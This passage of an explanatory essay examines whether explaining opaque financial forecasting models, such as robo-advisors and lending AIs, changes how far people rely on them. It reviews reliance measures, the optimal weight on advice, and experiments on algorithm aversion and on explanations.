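# Does explaining an opaque forecasting model change how far people rely on it in financial decisions?

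## What counts as an explanation, and what counts as relying on a model too much?

An opaque forecasting model, or black box, is a predictive model whose users cannot see or follow how it turns inputs into an output. Banks use such models to assess loan applicants. Robo-advisors, online services that use an algorithm to recommend a portfolio based on a customer's answers, may use them to choose investments. General-purpose chatbots will also produce market forecasts on request. Opacity depends partly on who is using the model. A neural network with millions of parameters is opaque to nearly everyone, but a one-line formula is just as opaque to a customer if the firm keeps it secret.

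The usual remedy is an explanation, meaning any account of how the model works or why it gave a particular output. People who recommend explanations tend to hope that users will follow the model more, and also that they will follow it more when it is right than when it is wrong. A persuasive explanation of a bad forecast achieves the first without the second, and the customer loses money.

Suppose an investor, Ana, is deciding how much to put into a share fund. She guesses that the fund will return 4% over the next year. Her robo-advisor's app forecasts 10%, but she can't inspect the model behind it. She revises her estimate to 7%. We can't tell from these three numbers alone whether she relied on the model too much or too little, although the question has a definite answer.

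### What a firm can disclose

*On the Explainability of Financial Robo-Advice Systems* (Vilone, Sovrano and Lognoul, 2024) treats an explanation as an answer to a question, given to produce understanding. This definition helps sort the things the app could show Ana, because they answer different questions.

| Disclosure | What it tells the user | Sample text |
|---|---|---|
| Global explanation | How the model works in general | "Our forecasts come from a statistical model fitted to 30 years of fund returns, earnings and interest rates." |
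| Local explanation | Why the model gave this output in this case | "This forecast is high because earnings at the fund's companies have grown quickly while interest rates are low." |
| Feature importance | How much each input counted | "Earnings growth 60%, interest rates 40%." |
| Counterfactual explanation | Which change in the inputs would have changed the output | "Had interest rates been one point higher, the forecast would have been 5%." |
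| Decision rule | The exact procedure | "If earnings growth is above 8% and interest rates are below 4%, forecast 10%; otherwise forecast 5%." |
| Uncertainty | How far the outcome may fall from the forecast, often as a prediction interval | "There is an 80% chance that the return will be between 2% and 18%." |
| Track record | How accurate past forecasts were | "Over the past 20 years our one-year forecasts have typically missed by about 6 points." |

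The categories overlap. A feature-importance chart can describe the whole model or a single forecast, and firms often combine several kinds of explanation. *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), an experiment for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, tested whether consumers can spot faulty credit decisions. It distinguished between a description of the data available to an algorithm, a list of the features that mattered, and the exact rule.

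The larger divide in the table is between the first five rows, which concern the model's logic, and the last two, which concern its accuracy. Ana could learn that earnings growth counted for 60% of the forecast without knowing whether the model usually misses by 6 points or by 24. A track record would show her the average error, but not whether this particular forecast is one of the bad ones. A local explanation sometimes could, for instance if it showed that the model had used last year's earnings for a company that has since collapsed. This is the best theoretical case for explaining a model's logic, but it requires Ana to notice the problem and know what to do about it. The explanation may also be faulty. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of experiments on AI-assisted decisions, Raees and Papangelis (2026) note that a correct prediction can come with an incorrect explanation,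 and the reverse.

The law already requires some disclosure. In the European Union, the directive on markets in financial instruments (MiFID II) requires investment firms to give retail clients a statement of how the advice suits their objectives, attitude to risk and capacity for loss, and automating the advice does not reduce this duty. Guidelines from the EU's securities regulator, summarised by Vilone and colleagues, add that firms should tell robo-advice clients how far humans are involved, what sources the advice draws on and that their own answers directly affect it. The General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of solely automated decisions that significantly affect them. The EU's AI Act will add duties for high-risk systems, including those that assess credit. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation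 moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The delay does not extend to chatbots, whose use banks must disclose to customers from August 2026 (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*). In the United Kingdom, Belton and colleagues wrote in February 2025 that the financial regulator's framework did not directly address the explainability of AI. The regulator's Consumer Duty does require firms to equip retail customers to make properly informed decisions and, where appropriate, to test whether their communications succeed. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B require a lender that refuses credit to state the specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them,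 with no exemption for complex models. Registered robo-advisors owe clients the same fiduciary duty as human advisers. Most of these duties concern reasons, data or suitability, so a firm could provide everything they require and Ana might still not know how far its forecasts usually miss.

### How experiments measure reliance

Reliance means accepting advice, adjusting towards it, or delegating the decision. Researchers most often measure it with a design known as the judge-advisor system, in which a participant makes an estimate, sees the advice, and then gives a final estimate. Payment usually depends on the accuracy of the final estimate.

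*The Risk of Algorithm Transparency* (Haubitz, Lehmann and colleagues, 2021) is a typical example from outside finance. Participants saw ten periods of demand for each of ten products and forecast demand in the eleventh period. They then saw an algorithm's forecasts and could revise their own. Everyone received the same numerical advice, but the researchers varied what people learned about the algorithm and how complex the described method was. Participants earned a fixed 50 cents plus up to 10 cents per product, reduced in proportion to their percentage error. They found out the actual demand only at the end.

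The experiment gives every group the same advice so that any difference in how far the groups move toward it must come from what they learned about the algorithm. But unless the researchers also vary the quality of the advice, they can observe whether an explanation makes people follow it more, but not whether it helps them tell a good forecast from a bad one.

The standard measure is the weight on advice, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the user moves:

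weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Ana started at 4%, saw 10% and finished at 7%, so her weight on advice is (7 − 4) ÷ (10 − 4) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means that the user ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that she adopted it fully. The measure works poorly when the advice is close to the first estimate. If Ana had started at 9.5% and moved to 10.5%, a change of one percentage point would have given a weight of 2, and if she had started at 10%, the weight would have been undefined. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) follows the common practice of resetting values above 1 to 1 and values below 0 to 0.

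People usually move less than halfway toward another person's advice. Logg and colleagues put the typical weight on such advice at 30 to 35%, and they point out that this lowers accuracy, because someone who gets advice from one randomly chosen peer should generally average the two estimates.

### Why a weight of 0.5 is neither good nor bad

The advice to average holds for peers because peers are, on average, equally good. A model may be far better than the user or far worse. Suppose that Ana's errors and the model's errors are both zero on average (neither systematically guesses too high or too low) and that they are independent of each other. Write σᵤ for the typical size of Ana's error and σₘ for the model's, both as standard deviations. If she puts weight w on the model, the variance of her final error is

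(1 − w)²σᵤ² + w²σₘ²

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives −2(1 − w)σᵤ² + 2wσₘ² = 0, and so the best weight is

w* = σᵤ² ÷ (σᵤ² + σₘ²)

which is the user's error variance divided by the sum of both variances. Let Ana's typical error be 12 points and consider two possible models.

| Model's typical error | Best weight on the model | Final estimate at that weight | Typical error at the best weight | Typical error at a weight of 0.5 |
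|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points | 144 ÷ (144 + 36) = 0.8 | 8.8% | 5.4 points | 6.7 points |
| 24 points | 144 ÷ (144 + 576) = 0.2 | 5.2% | 10.7 points | 13.4 points |

With the good model, Ana's 0.5 is underreliance, because she would have done better to copy the forecast outright (a typical error of 6). With the bad model, the same 0.5 is overreliance, because she would have done better without the app (a typical error of 12). An explanation that moved her from 0.5 to 0.7 would help in the first case and hurt in the second.

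Independence is a strong assumption, particularly in finance, where an unforeseen crash makes every optimistic forecast wrong at once. The teaching note *Combination of Forecasts* derives the more general result. If c is the covariance between the two errors, the best weight on the model is (σᵤ² − c) ÷ (σᵤ² + σₘ² − 2c). If the correlation between Ana's errors and the model's is 0.5, c is 36 for the good model and the best weight rises from 0.8 to 1. For the bad model, c is 144 and the best weight falls from 0.2 to 0. The less accurate forecaster deserves less weight as the correlation rises. The best weight stays at one half whatever the correlation only if the two are equally accurate.

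The same formula can describe what people do as well as what they should do. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, model a decision maker who weights each source by its perceived precision, or how small she believes its errors are. On this account, Ana's 0.5 means that she believes the model is exactly as accurate as she is. An explanation changes her behaviour by changing that belief, and it improves her decisions only if it makes the belief more accurate.

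Reliance is calibrated when it follows the model's accuracy in this way, case by case. The average weight a person gives the model across many decisions can hide a lack of calibration. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) summarises work by Balakrishnan and colleagues, who found that people rely too heavily on algorithms when their own insight is worth more, and too lightly when it is worth less. Someone who always moves halfway towards the model's forecast makes both mistakes, though her average may look sensible.

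### Trust, and measures that count both kinds of mistake

Trust is an attitude, which researchers measure by questionnaire, and it should not be used as a stand-in for reliance. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, argue that overreliance is a matter of behaviour. Trust shapes a person's intention to rely, but so do the wish to save time and the wish to avoid risk. Ana might distrust the app and follow it anyway because she has twenty minutes and no better source. She might also report great trust in a model because it tends to agree with her, and her rating would then be a poor guide to what she would do when they disagree.

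For decisions with a right and a wrong answer, overreliance means accepting incorrect advice and underreliance means rejecting correct advice. Simple agreement rates mix the two. If a model is right 70% of the time, a user who accepts everything scores 70% accuracy and has exercised no judgment at all. Raees and Papangelis describe a pair of measures that avoid this by looking only at cases in which the user and the model start out disagreeing:

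- Relative AI reliance covers cases in which the user was wrong and the model right. It is the share in which she switched to the correct advice.
- Relative self-reliance covers cases in which the user was right and the model wrong. It is the share in which she kept her own correct answer.

An invented example shows why the scores have to stay separate. Ana judges whether each of 100 funds will beat cash. In 40 cases she starts out wrong and the model is right, and in 20 cases she is right and the model is wrong. With no explanation, she switches to the model's answer in 30 of the 40 and keeps her own in 5 of the 20, for scores of 0.75 and 0.25. With an explanation, she switches in 36 of the 40 and keeps her own answer in 2 of the 20, for scores of 0.9 and 0.1. Her correct answers among these 60 cases rise from 35 to 38. But in each condition she switches at the same rate whether the model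 is right or wrong, 75% without the explanation and 90% with it. She does better only because she follows the model more often and it is right in most of these cases. If it had been wrong in most of them, the same increase in switching would have lowered her score.

These measures are new, and the pair just described dates from 2023. The review found 22 studies since 2018 that met its standard for measuring appropriate reliance by behaviour, and only ten used that pair. Even among these 22 better-measured studies, 20 recruited novices and seven simulated the AI instead of using a real system.

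A numerical forecast, such as 10%, is never simply right or wrong. The equivalent test is therefore whether an explanation leads people to put more weight on accurate forecasts and less on inaccurate ones, or whether it brings their final estimates closer to the truth.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Researchers use two terms for people's general leanings for or against algorithms, and often present them as rival findings. The first, algorithm aversion, is the tendency to choose a human forecaster over an algorithm that forecasts better. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named it in *Algorithm Aversion*. In five studies, they asked participants to predict either how well business students had done on their course or how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. Participants then chose whether a statistical model's forecasts or a human's would determine their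 bonus. Human forecasters made 15 to 29% more error than the model in the student task and 90 to 97% more in the airline task. Before choosing, participants had seen how the model performed, how the human performed, both or neither. Those who had seen the model's imperfect forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it beat the human.

Logg and colleagues point out that participants in the study who had seen no results chose the algorithm more often than the human. The study therefore doesn't show that people dislike algorithms in general, though later writers have often cited it as proof that they do. Logg and colleagues ran their own experiments, in which they kept the advice identical and changed only its label. In one, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received the advice "163 pounds" and revised their guesses. They gave the advice a weight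 of 0.45 when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm and 0.30 when it was labeled as coming from other people. The pattern recurred for song rankings (0.37 against 0.21) and for guesses about romantic attraction (0.38 against 0.26). Logg and colleagues called this algorithm appreciation. On average, 119 researchers asked to predict the result of the attraction experiment expected the opposite.

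The two findings are compatible because participants faced different decisions. In one case they made an all-or-nothing choice, often between the algorithm and their own judgment and after seeing the algorithm err. In the other they could adjust partially toward the advice, which was compared with advice from another person, and they had not seen any errors. Appreciation of the algorithm also weakened when people had to choose between it and themselves, and among professional forecasters.

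Neither term shows whether people rely on algorithms as much as they should. The advice in the photograph task was almost perfect (the true weight was 164 pounds), so people who "appreciated" the algorithm and moved 45% of the way toward its advice still relied on it far too little. In both papers, the advice was generally better than the participants' own guesses, so more reliance nearly always improved their estimates. Real customers can't be sure that the advice they get is better than their own judgment.

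### Why finance is a hard case

Investment forecasts can eventually be checked against the actual return, but one outcome is weak evidence of how good a forecast was. The good model above has half of Ana's typical error. If both sets of errors are independent and normally distributed, her own guess will still be closer to the actual return in about 30% of years. In a photograph task, an experimenter can confidently label an answer correct or incorrect. But if Ana rejects a forecast of 10% and the fund then loses 5%, the experimenter can't tell from that result whether she was perceptive or ignored good advice and got lucky.

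The outcomes also arrive late. Participants in the student task of Dietvorst and colleagues could see 15 forecasts scored in one short session. Scoring 15 one-year return forecasts made one after another takes 15 years, and the firm has probably replaced the model by then.

People without feedback fall back on other cues, such as whether the adviser agrees with them. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018), a psychological study from outside finance, explains why this can work. When a judge and an adviser decide independently, they agree more often if the adviser is more accurate, but the size of this effect depends on the judge's own accuracy. For a choice between two options, a judge who is right 90% of the time will agree with a 60%-accurate adviser in 58% of cases and with an 80%-accurate adviser in 74%, a gap she could learn to notice. A judge who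 is right 55% of the time, which would be respectable for predicting whether a share will rise, will agree with them in 51% and 53% of cases, so the two advisers will look the same to her. Overconfidence makes this worse. A judge who is 80% sure of her answer should give a dissenting adviser a 20% chance of being right, so an overconfident investor will trust a good model less each time it contradicts her.

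Differing preferences also make reliance harder to score. A recommendation such as "hold 80% in shares" depends not only on a forecast but also on how much risk the customer wants and can afford. Two investors who accept the same forecast may properly choose different portfolios, and an experimenter who counts the cautious one as underrelying has mistaken a preference for an error. The experimenter also cannot assume that the recommendation already reflects the customer's situation. Scherer and colleagues, whose study Vilone and colleagues report, collected 243,000 pairs of investor profiles and recommended portfolios from 16 German robo-advisors and found that the services largely ignored relevant facts about their customers. An investor who overrides such a recommendation because most of her wealth is in her employer's shares is using information that the algorithm left out.

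## In experiments, does describing the model's logic make people follow it more?

Describing a model's logic made people follow it more in some experiments, but in others it made no difference or made them follow it less. In one experiment, two descriptions of identical forecasts had opposite effects. The results are hard to compare partly because researchers use "explanation" for very different things, from a clause about where the data came from to a lesson in investment principles or the full arithmetic of a neural network. There is no obvious reason to expect these to have the same effect.

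Most of these experiments didn't vary the quality of the advice, so they can show whether a description makes people follow a model more, but not whether people follow it when they should.

### A lemonade stand with an adviser

Ben David, Resheff and Tron (2021), in *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors*, asked 449 people in the United States to run a virtual lemonade stand for two weeks of game time. They recruited on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and excluded another 65 people who finished too quickly to have been paying attention. Each game day, players saw the price of lemons and a weather forecast that was right 80% of the time, then decided how many cups to make, from 1 to 10. A cup cost about half a coin to make and sold for one coin, and unsold cups were worthless the next day. Customers wanted 8 to 10 cups in sunny weather,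 3 to 7 in cloudy weather and no more than 2 in rain. Each coin was worth 2 US cents, so players had only a small amount of real money at stake.

On the third day an adviser appeared. The player chose a number of cups, then saw the adviser's number, and could either switch to it or keep her own. She couldn't settle on something in between, so the experiment measures adoption as a yes or a no and not as a weight on advice. The adviser worked in the same way for everyone. Only the wording of its recommendation differed, and Ben David and colleagues assigned one of five versions at random:

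- A human expert recommends 6 cups.
- An algorithm recommends 6 cups (no explanation).
- An algorithm recommends 6 cups, based on several years of data from lemonade stands (a global explanation).
- The same sentence, with the player's previous sales and market demand added to the list of data (the "feature-based" version, a stand-in for a local explanation).
- The sentence about several years of data, with the words "with 90 percent certainty" added.

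Participants got no explanation beyond these clauses. They didn't learn how much any input counted, or why today's number was 6 and not 5. The last version adds a claim about accuracy, which has little to do with the model's logic.

The claim of 90% certainty was also the only description that made players more likely to take the advice when it was first offered. Of the players who read it, 73% took the advice, against an average of about 57% for the other versions (p = 0.03). With no explanation, 58% took it. The sentence about the data and the longer list of inputs did not persuade more people to try the algorithm. Calling the adviser a human expert did not help either, as 56% took the advice.

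For the next few days, the advice matched each day's demand exactly. Average adoption rose from 60% to 85.5%, and the wording made little difference. Adoption rose less in the group that had read about 90% certainty than in the group with no explanation, as one would expect if people no longer need to be told an adviser is reliable once they have seen it for themselves.

Ben David and colleagues then made the adviser give bad advice. On day 7, every player saw a sunny forecast and a recommendation to make 10 cups, but nobody bought any. A player who followed the advice lost about 5 coins, or 10 cents. The next day, adoption fell by 41% among players with no explanation, 16% among those with the feature-based explanation and 21% among those with the stated certainty. This result favours explanations the most, and the differences appear large.

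These results are weaker evidence than they first appear. The percentages are proportional falls, so the 54% adoption in the group with no explanation on the day after the failure implies about 92% the day before. This group therefore had further to fall. When Ben David and colleagues compared how many people took the advice on day 8 itself, allowing for age, gender and questionnaire answers, adoption was higher with the two fuller explanations than with none, but only at the 10% significance level. The p-values for the falls were 0.0498 and 0.0445, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. With three explanations each compared to none at six stages of the game, about one of the eighteen comparisons should cross that threshold by chance alone, and the researchers report no correction for this. The result is suggestive, and somebody should repeat the experiment with more players.

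If the effect holds up, it was good for players in this game, because the adviser went back to giving accurate advice after its one failure. The adviser also had information that players lacked. Even on a day that was certain to be sunny, a player could only guess whether customers would want 8, 9 or 10 cups, while the adviser had the exact number. Dropping it over one bad day was a mistake, and the fuller wordings seem to have prevented some people from making it. But those wordings would not have helped a player tell a single miss from a broken model. If the adviser had stopped working on day 7, players would have seen the same clause and might well have followed the advice just as much while losing money every day.

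The explanations had not made players any readier to try the algorithm, but they did make players value it more. On the last day, the advice stopped being free and players stated what they would pay to keep it. The average was 1.0 coin with no explanation and about 1.8 coins across the three explanations, a difference of 1.5 cents. The increase was statistically significant for the sentence about the data (p = 0.015) and the stated certainty (p = 0.006), but fell just short for the feature-based explanation (p = 0.057).

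However, willingness to pay for advice is a poor sign that it is worth the price. In *Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice*, Hanaki, Mao and colleagues sold participants advice on stock prices from algorithms, financial experts and peers. Participants bid most for the algorithms' advice and relied on it as heavily as on the experts', although the algorithms' forecasts were no better than the others'.

The wording also mattered less than convenience. From day 11, players could press a button that let the adviser decide without showing them its number, and adoption rose from 66% to 94%. Ben David and colleagues suggest that people find financial decisions a burden and are glad to hand them over. But players had only a few dollars at stake and may have just wanted to finish.

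### Teaching people the investment principles

A one-line label is a weak test of whether understanding a model makes people use it. *Financial education and digital asset management* (Litterscheidt and Streich, 2020) tested a fuller explanation in a laboratory at the University of Munich. Participants earned a budget by working on a task, then invested it over four periods in three assets whose values moved randomly. Their pay depended on the final value of their portfolio. They could hand all or part of the budget to a robo-advisor for a proportional fee. The robo-advisor asked about their attitude to risk, assigned them a risk profile, bought a matching portfolio and restored its proportions after every period. Some participants also received detailed information about the principles behind the algorithm. The trial's 2019 registration, *Financial Education and Advice*, gives a planned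 sample of 200 students, half of them in the informed group.

The informed participants were more inclined to delegate. This is probably the best evidence that explaining an investment algorithm's logic can raise reliance on it, because the explanation was real and the decision involved the participants' own earnings and a fee.

It is harder to say why the lesson worked, because it also changed how people invested for themselves. Informed participants diversified more and took less risk, even though they described themselves as less risk-averse than the others did. Evidently they had learned some finance as well as how the robo-advisor worked. They may have delegated because they now understood the algorithm, or because they now believed that spreading money across assets and rebalancing it is worth paying for. The difference matters for predicting the effect of describing other kinds of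 model, because this robo-advisor followed ordinary investment principles that a student could think through and agree with, whereas describing a model that has found its own patterns in thirty years of prices would not teach such principles.

The extra delegation was worthwhile only if the robo-advisor did better than participants would have done alone by more than its fee. If greater diversification improved the informed participants' own portfolios, the lesson made them more willing to buy the service while reducing their need for it.

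### When the method turns out to be simple

The judge-advisor experiment by Haubitz and colleagues, described above, grew out of a tool the team had built for an equipment manufacturer to recommend which spare parts to stock. The company showed its planners how the tool worked, expecting them to follow it more closely. The planners said they liked the openness, but nobody knew whether it made them follow the advice more.

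All 509 participants saw the same demand forecasts. One group learned only that an algorithm had made them. Another group learned that each forecast was the average of the previous ten periods, and saw the formula applied to an example. The third group read that the forecasts came from a neural network, a model that had learned patterns from 100,000 simulated demand histories. They also got an introduction to how such networks work and all the calculations needed to reproduce a forecast. Both descriptions were true, since the two methods gave the same forecasts.

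| What participants learned | Self-rated understanding (1–7) | Complexity for the task (4 = appropriate) | Weight on advice | Average error of final forecast (units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that an algorithm made the forecast | 3.65 | not asked | 49.3% | 111.2 |
| It was an average of ten periods | 6.36 | 3.02 | 36.5% | 135.0 |
| It came from a neural network | 4.64 | 4.55 | 55.6% | 106.8 |

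People gave the algorithm's advice 13 percentage points less weight when they learned that its method was an average (p < 0.001), and 6 points more when they learned that it was a neural network (p = 0.019). Reliance was lowest among the people who understood the algorithm best.

The participants who were told that the algorithm was an average also did worst, with an error 21% higher than those given no explanation. The researchers measured error as the distance from the fixed mean around which each product's simulated demand fluctuated, so luck in a single period doesn't distort the comparison. The group told it was a neural network did slightly better than the group given no explanation, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.17). The algorithm had an error of 66.2 units, so the participants who knew nothing about it could have cut their error by 40% by copying it. For demand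 of this kind, an average of past periods is the best available forecast, and every group gave it too little weight.

The formula for the best weight in the previous section gives a rough idea of how accurate these participants thought the algorithm was compared with themselves. If the two errors are independent, someone who puts weight w on a forecast is acting as though the model's typical error, divided by her own, were √((1 − w) ÷ w). A weight of 49.3% gives a ratio of 1.01, which means treating the algorithm as an equal. At 36.5% the ratio is 1.32, so participants who knew about the average acted as if the algorithm's errors were a third larger than their own. At 55.6% it is 0.89, or errors 11% smaller. These figures show how much a true sentence about the method could change people's implied opinion of the same forecast. They are imprecise because the participants and the algorithm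 were looking at the same ten periods, so their errors were surely correlated.

Haubitz and colleagues argue that an average is unpopular because it falls short of what people expect from an algorithm. They point to a survey by Logg and colleagues in which 42% of respondents thought of an algorithm as a set of mathematical equations and 26% as a step-by-step procedure, while only 14% expected a single formula or piece of logic. Participants' ratings of the method's complexity fit this account. Among those who rated it as simpler than appropriate, each further point toward "too simple" on the seven-point scale went with about 15 percentage points less weight on the advice. Those who thought the method too complex followed it about as much as those who thought it suitable. Once the researchers took these ratings into account, it no longer mattered which of the two descriptions a participant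 had read.

The ratings are weaker evidence than the comparison between groups, because participants gave them after finishing their forecasts. Someone who had already decided to ignore the advice might well have called the method too simple to justify that decision. It is also harder to explain why participants gave more weight to advice from the neural network than why they gave less to advice from the average. They expected the average's advice to be less valuable than advice with no explanation, rating it 4.90 out of 7 against 5.57. But they rated the neural network's advice 5.47, so they gave it more weight without expecting it to be more valuable.

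The participants were not necessarily foolish to be wary of an average. An average ignores trends, so a participant who thought she saw one in the chart had a sensible reason to depart from the advice. The researchers had simulated demand without any trend, but she had only ten points from which to work that out. In a share market, a customer who learned that her adviser's forecast was just the mean of the last ten years could also reasonably doubt it. The experiment shows that an honest explanation can drive people away from a good model.

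Explaining the algorithm also made people follow it less in a preliminary study with 541 students in an operations management class. They chose which bicycle parts to stock under a weight limit, with course credit depending on the results. The advice came from a simple procedure that ranks the parts by value per unit of weight and takes them from the top until it reaches the limit. For these problems, it gave the best possible answer. Students who didn't know the procedure adopted the advice in full about 77% of the time, and an explanation lowered this by 7.6 percentage points. It also lowered their ratings of the algorithm's competence and reliability. Even so, 95% of the 450 students in that class who were asked said they would want to know how such an algorithm worked.

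*Keep It Mystic?* (Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues, 2020) had already reported that explaining a simple and optimal forecasting algorithm made participants use its advice less and perform worse. In the 2022 version of the larger study, published in *Production and Operations Management*, Haubitz and colleagues drew on a set of experiments and called the pattern a plateau curve, in which reliance rises with perceived complexity until the method seems adequate and then levels off. All this evidence comes from one team in Cologne. The participants in the main experiment were also unusually attentive, because they had to pass a comprehension test that bank customers don't face. Of the 1,322 people who agreed to take part, 626 failed it at the first attempt and went no further.

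There is also some reason to doubt that the plateau holds in finance. Verdickt and Stradi showed 3,600 Americans predictions for the S&P 500 share index from human analysts, an AI system or a combination (described in the University of Auckland's *Do investors trust AI for stock market predictions?*, 2024). Investors responded more to the human analysts, and the more complex they believed a model to be, the less likely they were to update their own expectations. The two results may be compatible, because Haubitz and colleagues' participants could see the neural network's calculations, whereas an investor told only that "AI" made a forecast has to imagine how it was made.

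### How much to tell

An experiment on gambling choices suggests that disclosing everything may not be safe, even if a complex method doesn't put people off. In *Humans in XAI* (2024), researchers in Germany gave 742 participants Holt and Laury's standard economic test of attitudes to risk. In it, people choose repeatedly between a safer and a riskier lottery while the odds change, and the point at which they switch shows how much risk they will bear. A computer character called Floka offered advice. Some participants also got a "transparent" explanation, which was meant to be complete, and others got a "guided" one, which gave only the crucial points. Other groups got an emotional explanation, an authoritarian one or none.

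Participants relied on the advice more with the guided explanation than with the transparent one. In some comparisons, people given no explanation also relied on the advice more than those given full transparency or one of the more human-centred appeals. Explanations that increased reliance didn't necessarily increase trust.

The researchers had predicted the advantage of guided explanations on the grounds that too much information overloads people. They cite an online experiment by You and colleagues (2022), in which participants who saw a detailed account were less inclined to follow advice than those who saw an aggregated account or none. But overload can't fully explain the results, because Haubitz and colleagues' participants followed the advice more after seeing a neural network's complete calculations, which are a lot of information. One possible reason for the difference is that the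 lottery explanations dealt mainly with the risks of the choice itself, not with how the adviser worked. Full information about a gamble gives people what they need to make up their own minds, and some will then disagree with the advice, whereas a neural network's arithmetic gives them very little basis for disagreeing.

If that is right, the lower reliance under full transparency may not have been a bad thing, because the best lottery, like the best portfolio, depends on how much risk a person wants to take.

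How the advice looks can matter as well. For *In Design and Humans we Trust?*, Breuer, Breuer and Renerken built several versions of a robo-advisor and asked participants to divide a hypothetical €50,000 among shares, funds and a safe deposit. Some saw a black-and-white screen with formal language, while others saw bright colours, chatty language and smileys. Participants accepted more of the advice from the colourful version. The researchers also compared a single question about risk tolerance with a questionnaire of 23 questions about income, wealth, experience and risk. Participants accepted the advice less after the longer questionnaire, although the researchers had expected it to make the advice more convincing by visibly basing it on more information about the customer. These results suggest that acceptance is a doubtful sign that people have understood an explanation.

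### Recent tests on investment and lending

The hope that explanations will make people rely more on financial forecasts rests on the idea that people ignore forecasts because they distrust the source. In 2009, Önkal and colleagues found that people discounted advice on a simple financial prediction task much more heavily when it came from software than when it came from a human. Breuer and colleagues report that Önkal's team suspected a lack of trust. Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2013), cited by Haubitz and colleagues, also attributed the neglect of good statistical forecasts to a general distrust of forecasting advice.

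Recent experiments with investment decisions offer little support for the idea that describing a model's logic makes people follow it more. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 South Korean employees with workplace pensions to spread a hypothetical pension balance over eleven products. Each participant then saw an AI-generated recommendation for either an aggressive or a conservative portfolio, and could revise their allocation. Half of the recommendations came with a short rationale. Because the portfolios were assigned at random, the researchers could measure reliance by comparing the two groups, without dividing by each person's first estimate. The gap between the groups' final portfolios was about 37% of the gap between the two recommendations, and the rationale didn't detectably change that share.

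Of the participants, 81% revised their portfolios, and 95% of those who did moved towards the recommendation, typically about half of the way. They did so even though neither recommendation took account of their circumstances. It is unclear whether following either one more closely would have helped, since the two produced no detectable difference in the Sharpe ratio, which measures expected return relative to risk. The aggressive advice increased both expected return and risk. It is therefore hard to call the rationale's lack of effect a failure. The rationale may have been too short to matter, or participants may already have assumed that such a recommendation had reasons behind it.

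Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, tested a stronger kind of reassurance that doesn't explain how the model works. They asked 520 people to imagine investing an inheritance through an online bank. Some read that a reliable agency had certified the robo-advisor's processes as unbiased. Others read that it was formally verified, meaning that a mathematical proof guaranteed it would take their investment preferences into account. In principle, such a proof is excellent evidence, because it covers every possible customer, while ordinary testing covers only the cases somebody thought to try. It had almost no effect on stated trust. The median sum people handed over was 30% higher with the verified adviser, but this difference was only descriptive, and the decision was imaginary. The assurances changed only how well people felt they understood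 the adviser, even though neither a certification nor a proof they hadn't read shows how it works.

Similarly, in a trial with real customers of a French robo-advisor, Boulu-Reshef, Direr and Louafi (2026) found no rise in acceptance when the firm explained its recommendations (*Algorithmic Transparency and Portfolio Choices*).

In one lending experiment, explanations clearly changed behaviour by making people follow the model less. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, had participants act as loan officers and decide whether to approve real $10,000 loans from a private American lender, using an AI's predictions of default. When the explanation showed that the AI penalised borrowers for being female or not White, participants were more likely to override the recommendation that would have maximised profit. Judged by profit alone, this is underreliance, but an override that cost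 the lender money could still be the right decision because American law forbids lenders to discriminate on those grounds.

When their bonuses depended on repayment, Chan's participants asked for the AI's predictions but avoided the explanations. They avoided them less when Chan framed the explanations as purely financial or hid the borrowers' demographic details. This suggests that people may avoid an explanation when they expect it to make profitable advice harder to follow.

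### What decides the direction

The results make more sense if people compare a description of a model's logic with what they had already assumed about it. They rely on the model more when the logic is better than they had assumed and less when it is worse. When it is roughly what they expected, the description has little effect. Most people would expect an algorithm that advises lemonade stands to use data about lemonade stands, and being told so didn't make them more willing to try it. A plain average fell short of what people expected from an algorithm. The principles behind the Munich robo-advisor were probably more sensible than the students had assumed, and the loan model's treatment of women was worse than Chan's participants were willing to accept.

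This account is an interpretation of experiments that differ in many other ways, and no one has yet tested it directly by measuring what people expect of a model before describing it to them. It also doesn't easily explain some details, such as why people gave the neural network more weight without seeing it as more valuable. The length and presentation of a description have effects of their own. But the account fits the results better than the idea that people want transparency and reward it, which can't explain why the algorithm that people understood best in these experiments was also the one they followed least.

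It also means that a description can raise or lower reliance regardless of how accurate the model is. Haubitz and colleagues raised the weight participants gave identical forecasts from 36.5% to 55.6% by choosing between two true descriptions, and a firm could do the same. Suppose Ana guesses that her fund will return 4% and then sees her app's forecast of 10%. If she reacted as the average participant did, she would revise her guess to about 6.2% after learning that the forecast was a simple average and to about 7.3% after learning that it came from a neural network, even though the forecast would be equally likely to be wrong in both cases.

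## What happened when working financial firms tested explanations?

Most people in the experiments above had only a few dollars, some course credit or an imaginary inheritance at stake. A customer investing her own savings has more reason to care how an algorithm arrived at its recommendation. The most direct evidence on whether an explanation makes real investors follow a recommendation comes from Boulu-Reshef and colleagues, who ran their trial inside the normal sign-up process of a French robo-advisor. The explanation they tested made no detectable difference. However, the trial could not show whether customers were right to accept or reject the algorithm's recommendation. Experiments with loan reviewers come closer to answering that, because borrowers eventually repay or default.

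### A chart in the sign-up process

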